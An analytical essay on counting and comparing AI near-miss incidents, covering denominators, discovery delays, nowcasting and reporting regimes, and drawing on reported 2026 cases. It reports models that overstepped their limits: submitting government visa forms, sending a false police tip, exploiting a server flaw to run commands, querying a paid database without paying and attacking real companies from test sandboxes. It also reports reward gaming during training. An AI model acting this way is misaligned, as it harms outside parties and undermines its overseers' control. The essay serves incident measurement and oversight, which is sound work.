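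Some interruptions change the kind of work a company does more than the amount. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month, because it had been building environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to ways of cheating. Engineers had introduced these faults earlier, and the freeze stopped them from adding more. Counting each flagged environment as a near miss on the day it was found would therefore make the freeze look like the worst month of the year.

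Anthropic also discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February, after it saw signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. Those three days still belong in the exposure, and any near misses in them belong in the count, because the model took those actions. A developer that left out both would remove some of the worst days from its record.

In October Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company had already done this for some high-risk tests. HuffPost's Greek edition reports in *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* that the restriction will stay until Anthropic has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect misbehaviour on live sites.

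While the restriction works, a model under internal evaluation can't submit a form to a real website, so a fall to zero in such events after October would not show that Claude had become more careful. The right denominator is the number of runs with live access. A period with no such runs should be left blank in the table, because a zero would suggest that the models had an opportunity and didn't take it. Models can still try to break out of a sealed sandbox, so the company can compare those attempts before and after the change. It also has to keep counting events outside evaluations. In one case Anthropic disclosed, a researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee.

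### A wider search for lesser cases

The restriction accompanied a report that Anthropic published on 9 October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the report covers four types of unintended behaviour, including submitting forms when the model shouldn't have and exploiting basic software flaws to run commands. Search Engine Journal reports that when a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server's code and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. It also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

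The report came out of the review that Anthropic had begun in July, but by then the company was looking for different things. According to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic looked first for incidents as serious as those of the summer, eventually including tests with deliberate internet access, and only then for less severe cases.

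Searching for more kinds of near miss could raise the count without any change in how often they happened. Suppose a developer has 5 serious and 200 lesser near misses in each of two years. In year 1 it searches only for serious ones and finds all 5. In year 2 it searches for both kinds and finds all 5 serious ones and half of the lesser ones, for a total of 105. The total is 21 times as high as in year 1, but separate rows for the two kinds would show 5 serious near misses in both years and no figure for lesser ones in year 1.

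Nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much the wider search added. The company didn't publish the number of incidents it had found, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage.

Detection can also change without a new search. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some flawed training environments as false alarms, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If reviewers used to reject half of 100 genuine flags and now reject a tenth, the count rises from 50 to 90 even though the environments are just as flawed as before. The company has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. A developer that does this should report the newly covered activity in a separate row for at least a year, because there are no earlier figures to compare it with.

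### When a near miss happened and when the company found it

The delays in Anthropic's own cases show how much the choice of date can matter.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
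| One visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

PJ Media reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, nine days after finding it, and the company's public report followed two days later. A count by publication date would put the tip in the last quarter of the year, although it happened and was found in the third. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable, so a developer may also want to publish how long such delays were.

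The visa application in the table was one of 20 that an Anthropic model submitted through the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites an official who dates 19 of them to August and one to May, but the article gives no year. PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, gives the dates as August 2025 and May 2026, which it attributes to a department official. HuffPost, citing foreign press reports, puts all 20 in 2026.

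The official mentioned August before May, which fits PJ Media's order, but this is weak evidence, and the year of the 19 applications remains uncertain. Anthropic took more than a year to find them if the year was 2025, but less than two months if it was 2026. An annual comparison depends on which year is correct.

| How one dates the applications | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By discovery | 0 | 20 |
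| By event, with PJ Media's dates | 19 | 1 |
| By event, with HuffPost's dates | 0 | 20 |

The company improved greatly between the two years if we use PJ Media's dates, but got much worse if we use HuffPost's. Grouping the forms by cause would shrink the difference. If one faulty test led to all 19 forms and another led to the form in May, the counts would be 1 and 1 with PJ Media's dates, or 0 and 2 with HuffPost's.

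Counting near misses by date of event measures hazard better than counting them by date of discovery, because it matches each near miss to the activity that produced it. Suppose a developer has 100 near misses in each of two years. In year 1 it finds 30 of them as they happen. In year 2 it starts searching old records, and by the end of the year it has found 40 more from year 1 and 70 from year 2. The count rises from 30 to 110 by date of discovery, but is 70 in both years by date of event.

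Counts by date of discovery are still useful for planning because they show how many cases reviewers had to deal with each month. They also never need revising, whereas counts by date of event keep growing as searches continue. In counts by date of event, the most recent period tends to look the safest because there has been the least time to search it.

### Estimating the near misses not yet found

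Epidemiologists face the same problem when reports of new infections arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows their methods for public databases of AI incidents, which usually record when a report appeared. Among 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, the average delay was 170 days. The method uses the available records to estimate how long reports usually take, and then estimates how many recent events have yet to appear. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. A simple version is:

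**estimated total = near misses found so far ÷ share normally found by this point**

Suppose a developer normally finds 40 percent of the near misses it will ever find by the end of the quarter in which they happen, 70 percent by the end of the next quarter, 90 percent by the one after, and all of them a quarter later. At the end of December its records look like this:

| Quarter of the event | Found so far | Share normally found by now | Estimated total |
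|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| April to June | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| July to September | 35 | 70% | 50 |
| October to December | 20 | 40% | 50 |

The raw counts fall by 60 percent over the year, but the corrected counts don't change. The last estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 20 cases. Chance alone could put it anywhere from about 31 to 77, even if the developer knows the 40 percent exactly.

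The correction assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same, which is a poor assumption for 2026. If a new monitor let the developer find 80 percent of near misses within the quarter, it would have found 40 of the last quarter's 50 by the end of December. Dividing by the old 40 percent would give 100, twice the true number. A one-off search also distorts the correction. It adds many old events with long delays, so the method projects a similar number of late discoveries in future, even if the company never runs such a search again. The developer should re-estimate the delays after each large change in detection. The estimate still excludes near misses that nobody ever finds.

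After correcting for delay, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adjusts for exposure. For self-driving cars, it uses the autonomous miles in California's official records and enters them as an offset, which fixes the exponent at 1 and so makes expected incidents proportional to miles. Deepfakes have no such record, so it uses a proxy that should rise and fall with the real exposure. The proxy is the number of stars given by users of the code-hosting site GitHub to eight major open-source deepfake projects. A star loses half its weight every 24 months to reflect old tools falling out of use, so 1,000 stars from four years ago count as 250.

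Stars are a weak measure of use. Someone who makes 10,000 deepfakes can give each project only one star, and many people who give stars never use the software. An AI developer can count its own activity directly, so it would need proxies mainly for years in which it kept poor logs. For example, it might estimate the number of agent actions in those years from its computing bills. The estimate would have to allow for any fall in the cost of an action, because the same bill would then represent more actions in later years.

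A third step adjusts for attention. The deepfake analysis includes the number of Google searches for the term, because heavy press coverage can bring in more reports. The equivalent inside a company would be the hours staff spend looking for near misses, which surely rose at Anthropic after July. But a real increase in danger also attracts attention, so adjusting for it may remove part of that increase.

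The small number of cases limits what any of these adjustments can achieve. The 75 incidents are spread over 128 months, and 57 percent of those months have none. If incidents had occurred at random at a constant rate, about 56 percent of months would have had none. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* concludes that statistical models of this kind can't determine risk on their own. It proposes that experts use the results to place each type of incident in one of six phases. One phase, "rapid expansion", is for incidents that increase faster than the deployment of the systems involved, which corresponds to an exponent above 1.

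That seems a sensible use of weak data for the public. A developer with complete logs can go further and publish an estimated rate with its interval, as long as it also publishes the delays and how much searching the estimate is based on.

### Moving a team of 40 people

A reorganisation can change departments' reporting rates while the company's overall rate stays the same. Suppose a research department has 400 staff who file 100 reports a year, and a security department has 200 who file 20. Research includes a 40-person model evaluation team that files 60 of the department's reports. The company then moves the team to security, and everyone keeps reporting as before.

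| Department | Staff and reports before | Rate per 1,000 staff before | Staff and reports after | Rate per 1,000 staff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 400 staff, 100 reports | 250 | 360 staff, 40 reports | 111 |
| Security | 200 staff, 20 reports | 100 | 240 staff, 80 reports | 333 |
| Both | 600 staff, 120 reports | 200 | 600 staff, 120 reports | 200 |

The reorganisation makes research appear less than half as willing to report as before, and security more than three times as willing. These figures therefore give a manager no reason to praise one department head or question the other.

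A move can even raise both departments' rates. If the 40 evaluators had filed only 6 of the 100 research reports, their rate would be 150 per 1,000, below the research average and above the security average. After the move, research would have 94 reports from 360 people (261 per 1,000) and security 26 from 240 (108 per 1,000). Both departments could claim an improvement, although the total is still 120 reports from 600 people. Medical researchers call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to.

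Anthropic made a larger, temporary move in early April 2026, when its security team began directing an effort across the company to harden its defences. Anthropic reports that it reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

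A headcount taken on 31 December would miss this transfer. Suppose 150 engineers spend three months in a security department of 200 people who normally file 100 reports a year. If the engineers report at the same pace, they add about 19 reports. Dividing the new total of about 119 by the 200 permanent staff gives 594 per 1,000, a 19 percent rise over the usual 500. But the engineers' three months of work equal 37.5 full-time years, so the correct denominator is 237.5 and the rate is still 500.

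Unlike the move of the 40 evaluators, Anthropic's transfer also changed the work the company did. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and the engineers who moved worked on the company's defences instead. This could have changed the total number of near misses as well as each department's share. Developing fewer features might have led to fewer mistakes, while engineers assigned to look for weaknesses might have found more of them.

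The transfer came before the July break-ins became known, so anyone comparing the months before July with those after would put most of this security work in the "before" period. If the work had already made Anthropic safer by June, the comparison would understate how much the company improved over the year.

### Connecting the figures from before and after a change

The simplest way to keep years comparable through a reorganisation is to classify near misses by activity instead of by department. Categories such as cyber evaluations, RL training, internal coding and work for customers can stay the same while the teams responsible for them change. If an evaluation moves from research to security, its near misses stay in the same row with the same denominator, while new activities get new rows.

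When a developer changes its categories, it can restate its past figures. To compare the security department before and after the evaluation team joined it, the developer would recalculate the earlier year as if the team had already been there. That gives 333 reports per 1,000 staff in both years. Restating requires records that name the team or activity behind each report, so a developer that kept only departmental totals can't do it.

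The developer can also restate past figures after changing its definition, if it still has the transcripts. Searching last year's records under this year's rule is better than adjusting last year's total, because reviewers apply the new rule to the actual events. Anthropic's October report came from this kind of search, which looked for lesser cases in records of earlier activity. Staff reports are harder to restate, because the developer can't go back and ask employees to report the lesser events they were told to ignore under the old rule.

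An overlap period helps when the old records aren't good enough. Suppose the fictional developer widens its definition of a near miss at the start of year 3. For three months, reviewers classify every report under both definitions, and count 60 near misses under the old one and 90 under the new one.

**link factor = count under the new rule ÷ count under the old rule = 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5**

If the company records 300 near misses in year 3 under the new rule, a direct comparison with year 2's 160 shows a rise of 88 percent. Multiplying 160 by 1.5 gives 240, which reduces the rise to 25 percent.

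The calculation assumes that the new rule would also have raised year 2's count by 50 percent. This can easily be wrong if the kind of work has changed. Suppose the overlap covers two activities. In cyber tests the new rule raises the count from 40 to 44, a link factor of 1.1. For agents that use websites it raises the count from 20 to 46, a factor of 2.3, because the new rule includes unwanted form submissions. If year 2 had 120 near misses in cyber tests and 40 on websites, applying the separate factors gives 132 + 92 = 224. The rise to 300 is then 34 percent. The single factor of 1.5 overstated year 2's total because agents used websites less in that year than during the overlap.

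The link factor is also subject to chance. If the new rule keeps all 60 old cases and adds 30, the factor's 95 percent interval runs from about 1.3 to 1.8. Year 2's equivalent total could then be anywhere from 212 to 284, and the rise in year 3 from 6 to 42 percent, before allowing for chance in the annual counts. A longer overlap narrows this range but takes more work, since reviewers have to apply two rules to every case. The overlap must use the same reports for both rules, because comparing three months under the old rule with the next three under the new one would mix the change of definition with whatever else changed in between.

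The health service in England had a similar break when it replaced its National Reporting and Learning System with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service. Hospitals and other organisations switched at different times between 2021 and 2024, so a national total for any month in that period would have combined reports from two systems. NHS England paused its regular publication of figures for individual organisations during the changeover. This avoided false comparisons but left the public without a continuous series while hospitals were recovering from the pandemic.

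An AI developer can more easily keep its series going, because it controls its own logs and can change every team's system on the same day. If it has neither an overlap between the old and new systems nor old records that it can search again, it should start a new series and mark the break in the table. If it joined the two series with a line, readers might see a trend that the company cannot check.

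## Comparing one company with another

A company comparing its own near-miss counts from two different years can search its old logs again or apply two counting rules to the same reports. Outsiders comparing two companies can't do either, because they don't have the logs and must start from what each company chose to disclose.

### What the public tallies count

The Mitiga executive who wrote for TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluations, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. The executive puts the true number at "most likely over 80", based on their own tally of company reports and documented cases, but gives no method. One account can also cover many events. Anthropic's account of the visa applications covers 20 forms, so counting each form separately would raise a total from 30 to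 49.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this.

| Source of the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

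Anthropic's documents supplied seven times as many cases as OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models misbehave seven times as often. METR used an AI agent to search public documents and included every individual incident described in enough detail, so a company that publishes only percentages would add nothing to the catalogue. METR also selected its own 18 cases from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, keeping the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

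The two tallies can't be combined to rank companies either, because they cover different kinds of incident. TechRadar's covers training and evaluations since July. METR's leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and METR believes most of its public cases happened in real use.

Both depend on how hard each company looks and how much it publishes:

**published count = near misses × share found × share published**

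Suppose company A has 50 near misses, finds 80 percent of them and publishes 90 percent of those, or 36. Company B has 200, finds 20 percent and publishes 25 percent of those, or 10. A's published count is 3.6 times B's, although B had four times as many near misses. Dividing by a perfect measure of exposure wouldn't correct this.

The comparison also depends on the date of the tally. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. A tally made at the end of August would have shown no break-ins for Google and three for Anthropic.

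Databases built from news coverage depend less on what companies admit, but they favour events that journalists notice. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three such databases into one of 9,001 incidents. They could compare 1,901 of these incidents with the company's US securities filings from before and after the incident, and found that companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. News databases are also a poor source for near misses, because newspapers rarely cover an attempt that a sandbox blocked.

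### Which denominators are public

The most detailed source on a single developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Companies can be liable for misstatements in such filings, so the figures are probably more reliable than those in a blog post.

The filing gives a headcount of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Ten reports would be 10.6 per 1,000 staff using the first figure and 1.9 using the second. An outsider who wants an average headcount for 2026 has to guess how hiring was spread over the 21 months between those dates.

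Compute figures are available in dollars. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and cloud capacity in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It spent more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 2025 figure covers both training and serving customers, which create different hazards.

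A dollar also buys different amounts of compute at different companies. Google designs its own chips, while Anthropic rents much of its capacity from cloud providers. If a company that rents pays 50 percent more than another company for the same compute, and both have the same number of near misses per unit of compute, the renter will have a third fewer near misses per dollar.

The largest compute figures are no use as denominators. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, and thezvi puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both figures mostly cover capacity that Anthropic will use in later years, so they don't measure the activity behind any near miss so far.

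Some figures in the filing show why headcount could be a misleading denominator. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint, and Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. A developer that relied less on agents could have the same headcount and far less agent activity.

AI developers publish only some figures on runs and agent activity. Anthropic has reported searching 141,006 evaluation runs in July and screening more than a billion agent decisions on one internal platform in August. OpenAI has reported "tens of millions" of coding trajectories over five months. Outsiders can't convert decisions into trajectories without knowing how many decisions a trajectory contains. At 20 decisions per trajectory, a billion decisions would be 50 million trajectories a month,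 and at 200 it would be 5 million.

System cards and risk reports often give shares, such as the percentage of training episodes that a fault affected. Readers can compare these shares between two companies only if both define an episode the same way.

Even basic figures such as headcount and compute aren't available for every developer. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a share offering, so the public can't use that filing to compare OpenAI with Anthropic on either figure.

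### Where the company ends

Headcount seems the easiest denominator to obtain for a listed company, but the listed company may be much larger than the AI developer inside it. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which belongs to Alphabet. SpaceX owns xAI (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*), and SpaceX's headcount includes rocket welders, who probably would not see an AI near miss.

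Alphabet had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024. Suppose 6,000 of them work in its AI laboratory and file 60 near-miss reports, 24,000 work on product teams that work with the models and file 30, and the rest file 30.

| Boundary | Reports | Staff | Reports per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 60 | 6,000 | 10 |
| Laboratory and product teams | 90 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Whole company | 120 | 183,000 | 0.66 |
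| Laboratory's reports, whole company's staff | 60 | 183,000 | 0.33 |

The first three rows are all legitimate, and the highest rate is 15 times the lowest. The last row is a mistake, because 177,000 of the people in its denominator could not have contributed to its count. This mistake is easy to make because the parent company publishes its headcount, while the laboratory may publish only its incidents.

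After a takeover, a developer may be counted under its new owner. If a laboratory with 3,000 staff and 60 reports joins a company of 20,000 that files none, the rate falls from 20 to 2.6 reports per 1,000 staff on the day the deal closes. Allmendinger and colleagues assign an incident to a listed company if that company, or a brand or subsidiary it owned at the time, provided or deployed the system. This is a sensible rule for dating ownership, but it doesn't settle which staff to count in the denominator, and it would leave the laboratory's incidents from before the takeover out of the new owner's count.

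The rule also links an incident to two companies when one provides the model and the other deploys it. That is reasonable for identifying which companies were involved, but adding up the companies' counts to get an industry total would count the incident twice.

The fairest headcount for comparing developers includes everyone who trains, tests or operates the models, whichever legal entity employs them, and no one else. Anthropic would then leave out some of its 5,300 staff, such as recruiters who never work with agents, and SpaceX would leave out nearly everyone who builds rockets. Each company would have to publish which teams it included, because outsiders can't work this out from an annual report.

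### Four developers and one contractor

Comparing companies separately also fails to show that several developers can depend on the same supplier. Irregular, the evaluation firm behind Anthropic's break-ins, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* explains that Irregular typically tells a model to carry out a cyberattack in what the model believes is a sealed environment. A misconfiguration left test systems connected to the internet, and models from all four companies attacked real organisations.

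Irregular notified the relevant developers in late July, according to Constantin, but the developers disclosed their cases separately over seven weeks. News reports presented the cases as separate breakouts. Irregular now says the cases were all part of one issue.

There are at least three ways to count these incidents. Counting by underlying fault gives one, and counting by developer gives four. Counting by break-in gives at least eight: three that Anthropic disclosed in July, three by Gemini, and at least one each by models from Meta and OpenAI.

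The choice matters to the firm's reputation. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language to make several compromises sound like a single incident. The firm's report of 14 August explained the fault but didn't say how many tests had ended in a real attack. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that Irregular had declined earlier that month to say whether other clients were affected. Even the number of affected developers is therefore a minimum.

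The four cases are not independent, so they are better evidence about one contractor's set-up than about standards across the industry or how often AI developers lose control of their tests. If each developer separately had a 10 percent chance of such a fault in a given spring, all four would have one in the same spring about once in 10,000 years. If they shared a contractor that had a 10 percent chance each spring of making the mistake for everyone, all four would have one about once in ten years.

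But the shared fault doesn't explain everything that followed. Constantin treats the episode as mainly a problem of supplier management and argues that a model that attacks during what it believes is an exercise is doing what it was asked to do. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told reporters that the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Four developers trained these models separately, so the models' willingness to attack real systems is partly separate evidence about each developer. A comparison should count the set-up fault once, under the contractor, and report the behavior of each developer's models separately.

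The right denominator for the models is the number of their runs that had the open connection. An example with three invented developers shows what happens with other denominators.

| Developer | All evaluation runs | Runs with the open connection | Runs that attacked a real system | Per 100,000 runs overall | Share of exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 4,000 | 8 | 4 | 0.2% |
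| B | 100,000 | 500 | 2 | 2 | 0.4% |
| C | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

Dividing by all runs makes A look twice as bad as B, mainly because A gave the contractor more work. Once connected, A's models attacked half as often as B's. C has a perfect record because it never hired the contractor, so nobody knows what its models would have done. With so few attacks, the difference between A and B could easily be chance, but the example shows that two denominators can rank the same developers in opposite orders.

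Only Irregular could give the number of exposed runs for every client, and that number would have to cover the same dates as the incidents. Constantin's article places the incidents in May, but Anthropic dates the earliest of its three to April, so a denominator limited to May would leave out relevant runs. Irregular's tests also last days or weeks, depending on the model and the type of test, so equal numbers of runs may not mean equal exposure.

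Dividing by headcount would give absurd results here. Irregular has 45 employees, so its eight break-ins come to 178 per 1,000 staff, while Anthropic's three come to 0.6 per 1,000. A developer could also improve its record by sending its riskiest tests to a contractor and leaving the results out of its own figures. To prevent this, the developer whose model ran the test should count both the near miss and the run in its figures, and the contractor should also report them in a separate table.

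### Comparing like with like

Hospitals have long faced a similar problem. A trauma centre treats sicker patients than a small clinic, so it will have more incidents even if its staff are just as careful. England's National Reporting and Learning System therefore compared acute hospitals with each other, and did the same for mental health services. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, penalises hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often. It compares hospitals within five groups, based on the share of their patients who also qualify for Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes.

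Medicare sorts roughly 3,000 hospitals into five groups of about 600. If there are eight leading AI developers, five groups would contain one or two each, and a company alone in its group would be average by definition. It makes more sense to group by type of work, comparing cyber tests with cyber tests and coding agents with coding agents.

An outside body could then combine the groups by calculating how many near misses a developer would have had at the industry's average rates. US hospitals already report infections this way.

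**standardised ratio = actual near misses ÷ expected near misses**

Suppose the industry averages 20 near misses per 10,000 cyber runs and 1 per 10,000 coding runs.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber runs | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Coding runs | 50,000 | 195,000 |
| Expected near misses | 100 + 5 = 105 | 10 + 19.5 = 29.5 |
| Actual near misses | 95 | 40 |
| Near misses per 10,000 runs | 9.5 | 2.0 |
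| Standardised ratio | 0.90 | 1.36 |

A's overall rate is nearly five times B's, but A had slightly fewer near misses than expected for its mix of work, and B had more. Chance could explain both differences from the average, because the 95 percent intervals for the ratio of observed to expected near misses include 1. They run from about 0.73 to 1.11 for A and 0.97 to 1.85 for B. The two ratios are also based on different mixes of work, so A would not necessarily do better than B on B's tasks.

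In a small industry, the average can be an unreliable benchmark because one developer may account for much of it. Suppose one developer conducts 80 percent of all runs and has three times the near-miss rate of the others. If the others' rate is 1, the industry average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The large developer's ratio to that average is 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15, so it looks only 15 percent worse than average. Comparing each developer with the average of the others gives the large developer's correct ratio of 3.

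Outside testers can avoid much of the problem by giving every model the same tasks. In July, AISI gave seven models the same cyber challenge and knew exactly how many runs each model had. But a shared test compares models under the tester's controls and leaves out the developers' own sandboxes, monitors and working habits, which may matter just as much to the risk of an accident.

### Choosing or padding a denominator to look better

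When companies compare themselves, each has a reason to choose the denominator that makes it look best. Suppose that in one year company A has 60 near misses in its evaluations and company B has 90.

| Denominator | Company A | Company B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 ÷ 2,000 = 30 per 1,000 | 90 ÷ 6,000 = 15 per 1,000 | B |
| Releases | 60 ÷ 3 = 20 per release | 90 ÷ 9 = 10 per release | B |
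| Agent actions | 60 ÷ 2 billion = 30 per billion | 90 ÷ 10 billion = 9 per billion | B |
| Evaluation runs | 60 ÷ 300,000 = 2 per 10,000 | 90 ÷ 300,000 = 3 per 10,000 | A |

B could truthfully announce that it is safer than A on three of four measures. Since these near misses happened in evaluations, the fourth measure is the relevant one, and B is 50 percent worse on it.

B could also change its rate on the fourth measure by adding 600,000 automated checks in which the model answers one simple question without tools. Its total would rise to 900,000 runs and its rate would fall to 1 per 10,000, half of A's. At five seconds each, the checks would take about 830 hours of model time, or a little over eight hours if 100 ran at once. The rate would fall by the same amount even if B had good engineering reasons for the checks and didn't intend to mislead anyone.

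One remedy is for each company to choose its denominator before the year begins. Medical researchers likewise register a trial's main outcome before they see any results, so that they can't pick a more flattering one later. The company would have to state which runs count, which teams and contractors it includes, how it groups repeated events and how it dates them. For example, counting only runs in which the model has tools and could have caused the near miss in question would exclude B's 600,000 checks.

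An auditor can then test the denominator with little work. If 300 runs drawn at random all meet the rule, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all runs break it. Padding on B's scale would show up in a handful of runs, because two in three would fail. The auditor should also compare the list of runs with computing bills, since a company could leave out its most dangerous runs along with their near misses.

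The count is much harder to audit. At B's true rate, 300 random runs would contain 0.09 near misses on average, so the auditor would almost certainly see none even if the company had hidden them all. The auditor would have to search far more runs, or plant staged near misses and see whether the company counts them. Evaluators working inside a developer, as Anthropic plans, would be well placed to do this if they can publish what they find. METR's experience with redacted evidence suggests they should settle in advance what they can publish.

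A denominator fixed in January may no longer suit a company's work by October, if its agents have taken on tasks that nobody had planned. The company should be free to add a better one, provided it keeps publishing the old one until the year ends.

### What the reporting rules ask for

Regulators could solve part of this problem by asking every developer for the same exposure data. The main rules and proposals of 2026 call for detailed accounts of individual incidents, but none of the published descriptions includes any reference to total runs, agents or hours.

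California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of these incidents with the companies' names removed. If reports double between two summaries, readers won't be able to tell whether activity doubled too.

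OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, describes the steps that precede an incident report. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It investigates, then decides whether the event meets the legal criteria. Two developers with the same events could report different numbers of incidents because one monitors more or interprets the criteria more strictly.

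The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, a report on a serious incident covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and the root cause. Companies must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and keep the records for at least five years. These details would greatly help an investigator, but none of them measures how much activity took place without an incident.

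Soon after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The process was new enough in October that exposure data could still be added. In their voluntary practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs. Those logs could supply a denominator, but only if developers also keep them for uneventful runs.

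More than 120 organisations have backed another proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework* describes a system in which members would report unauthorised access, data breaches and similar events, document near misses, and preserve evidence such as prompts and records of what agents did. Its designers modelled it on NASA's aviation reporting system, so, like that system, it would probably be good for finding hazards but poor for calculating rates.

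Adding exposure data would take little extra work. Each quarter, a developer could state how many evaluation runs and agent trajectories it had for each kind of activity, what share it monitored, and how many of its staff and contractors could file a report. SAFE's organisers are asking for public comments, so someone could propose this before members build their systems.

### Secrecy and confidential pooling

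Developers have serious reasons to withhold this information. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. SAFE offers no formal legal protection. A detailed report could also help an attacker if the weakness hasn't been fixed, and a company about to sell shares has an interest in avoiding alarming numbers.

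These arguments apply mostly to accounts of incidents. Totals of runs or compute reveal little about fault, but competitors can learn from them how a company trains its models and how fast it is expanding.

A company can't hide those totals by publishing a rate instead if it also discloses its near-miss count. If it reports 60 near misses and a rate of 2 per 10,000 runs, anyone can divide the count by the rate and get 300,000 runs. Publishing the rate as a range, such as 1 to 3 per 10,000, would place the total anywhere from 200,000 to 600,000 runs, but it would also make the comparison between companies less precise.

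Developers could also pool their figures confidentially, by sending their counts and denominators to a trusted outside body that would check the definitions and tell each developer how it compares with the rest. US airlines do something like this through the federal Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. The non-profit MITRE combines their data, and each airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing a named rival's figures.

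Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but details of how companies use it are unclear. The agreement would also have to cover a measure of exposure, a new category, to support comparisons of near-miss rates.

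With so few members, a pool would let developers work out one another's figures. If two developers contribute and the pool publishes a total of 150 near misses in 600,000 runs, the one with 60 in 300,000 knows that its rival had 90 in the other 300,000. With four members, any three could combine their figures to work out the fourth's. The pool could publish only ranges, or publish once a year so that the figures are less useful to competitors, but it can't offer the anonymity that an airline has in a pool of dozens.

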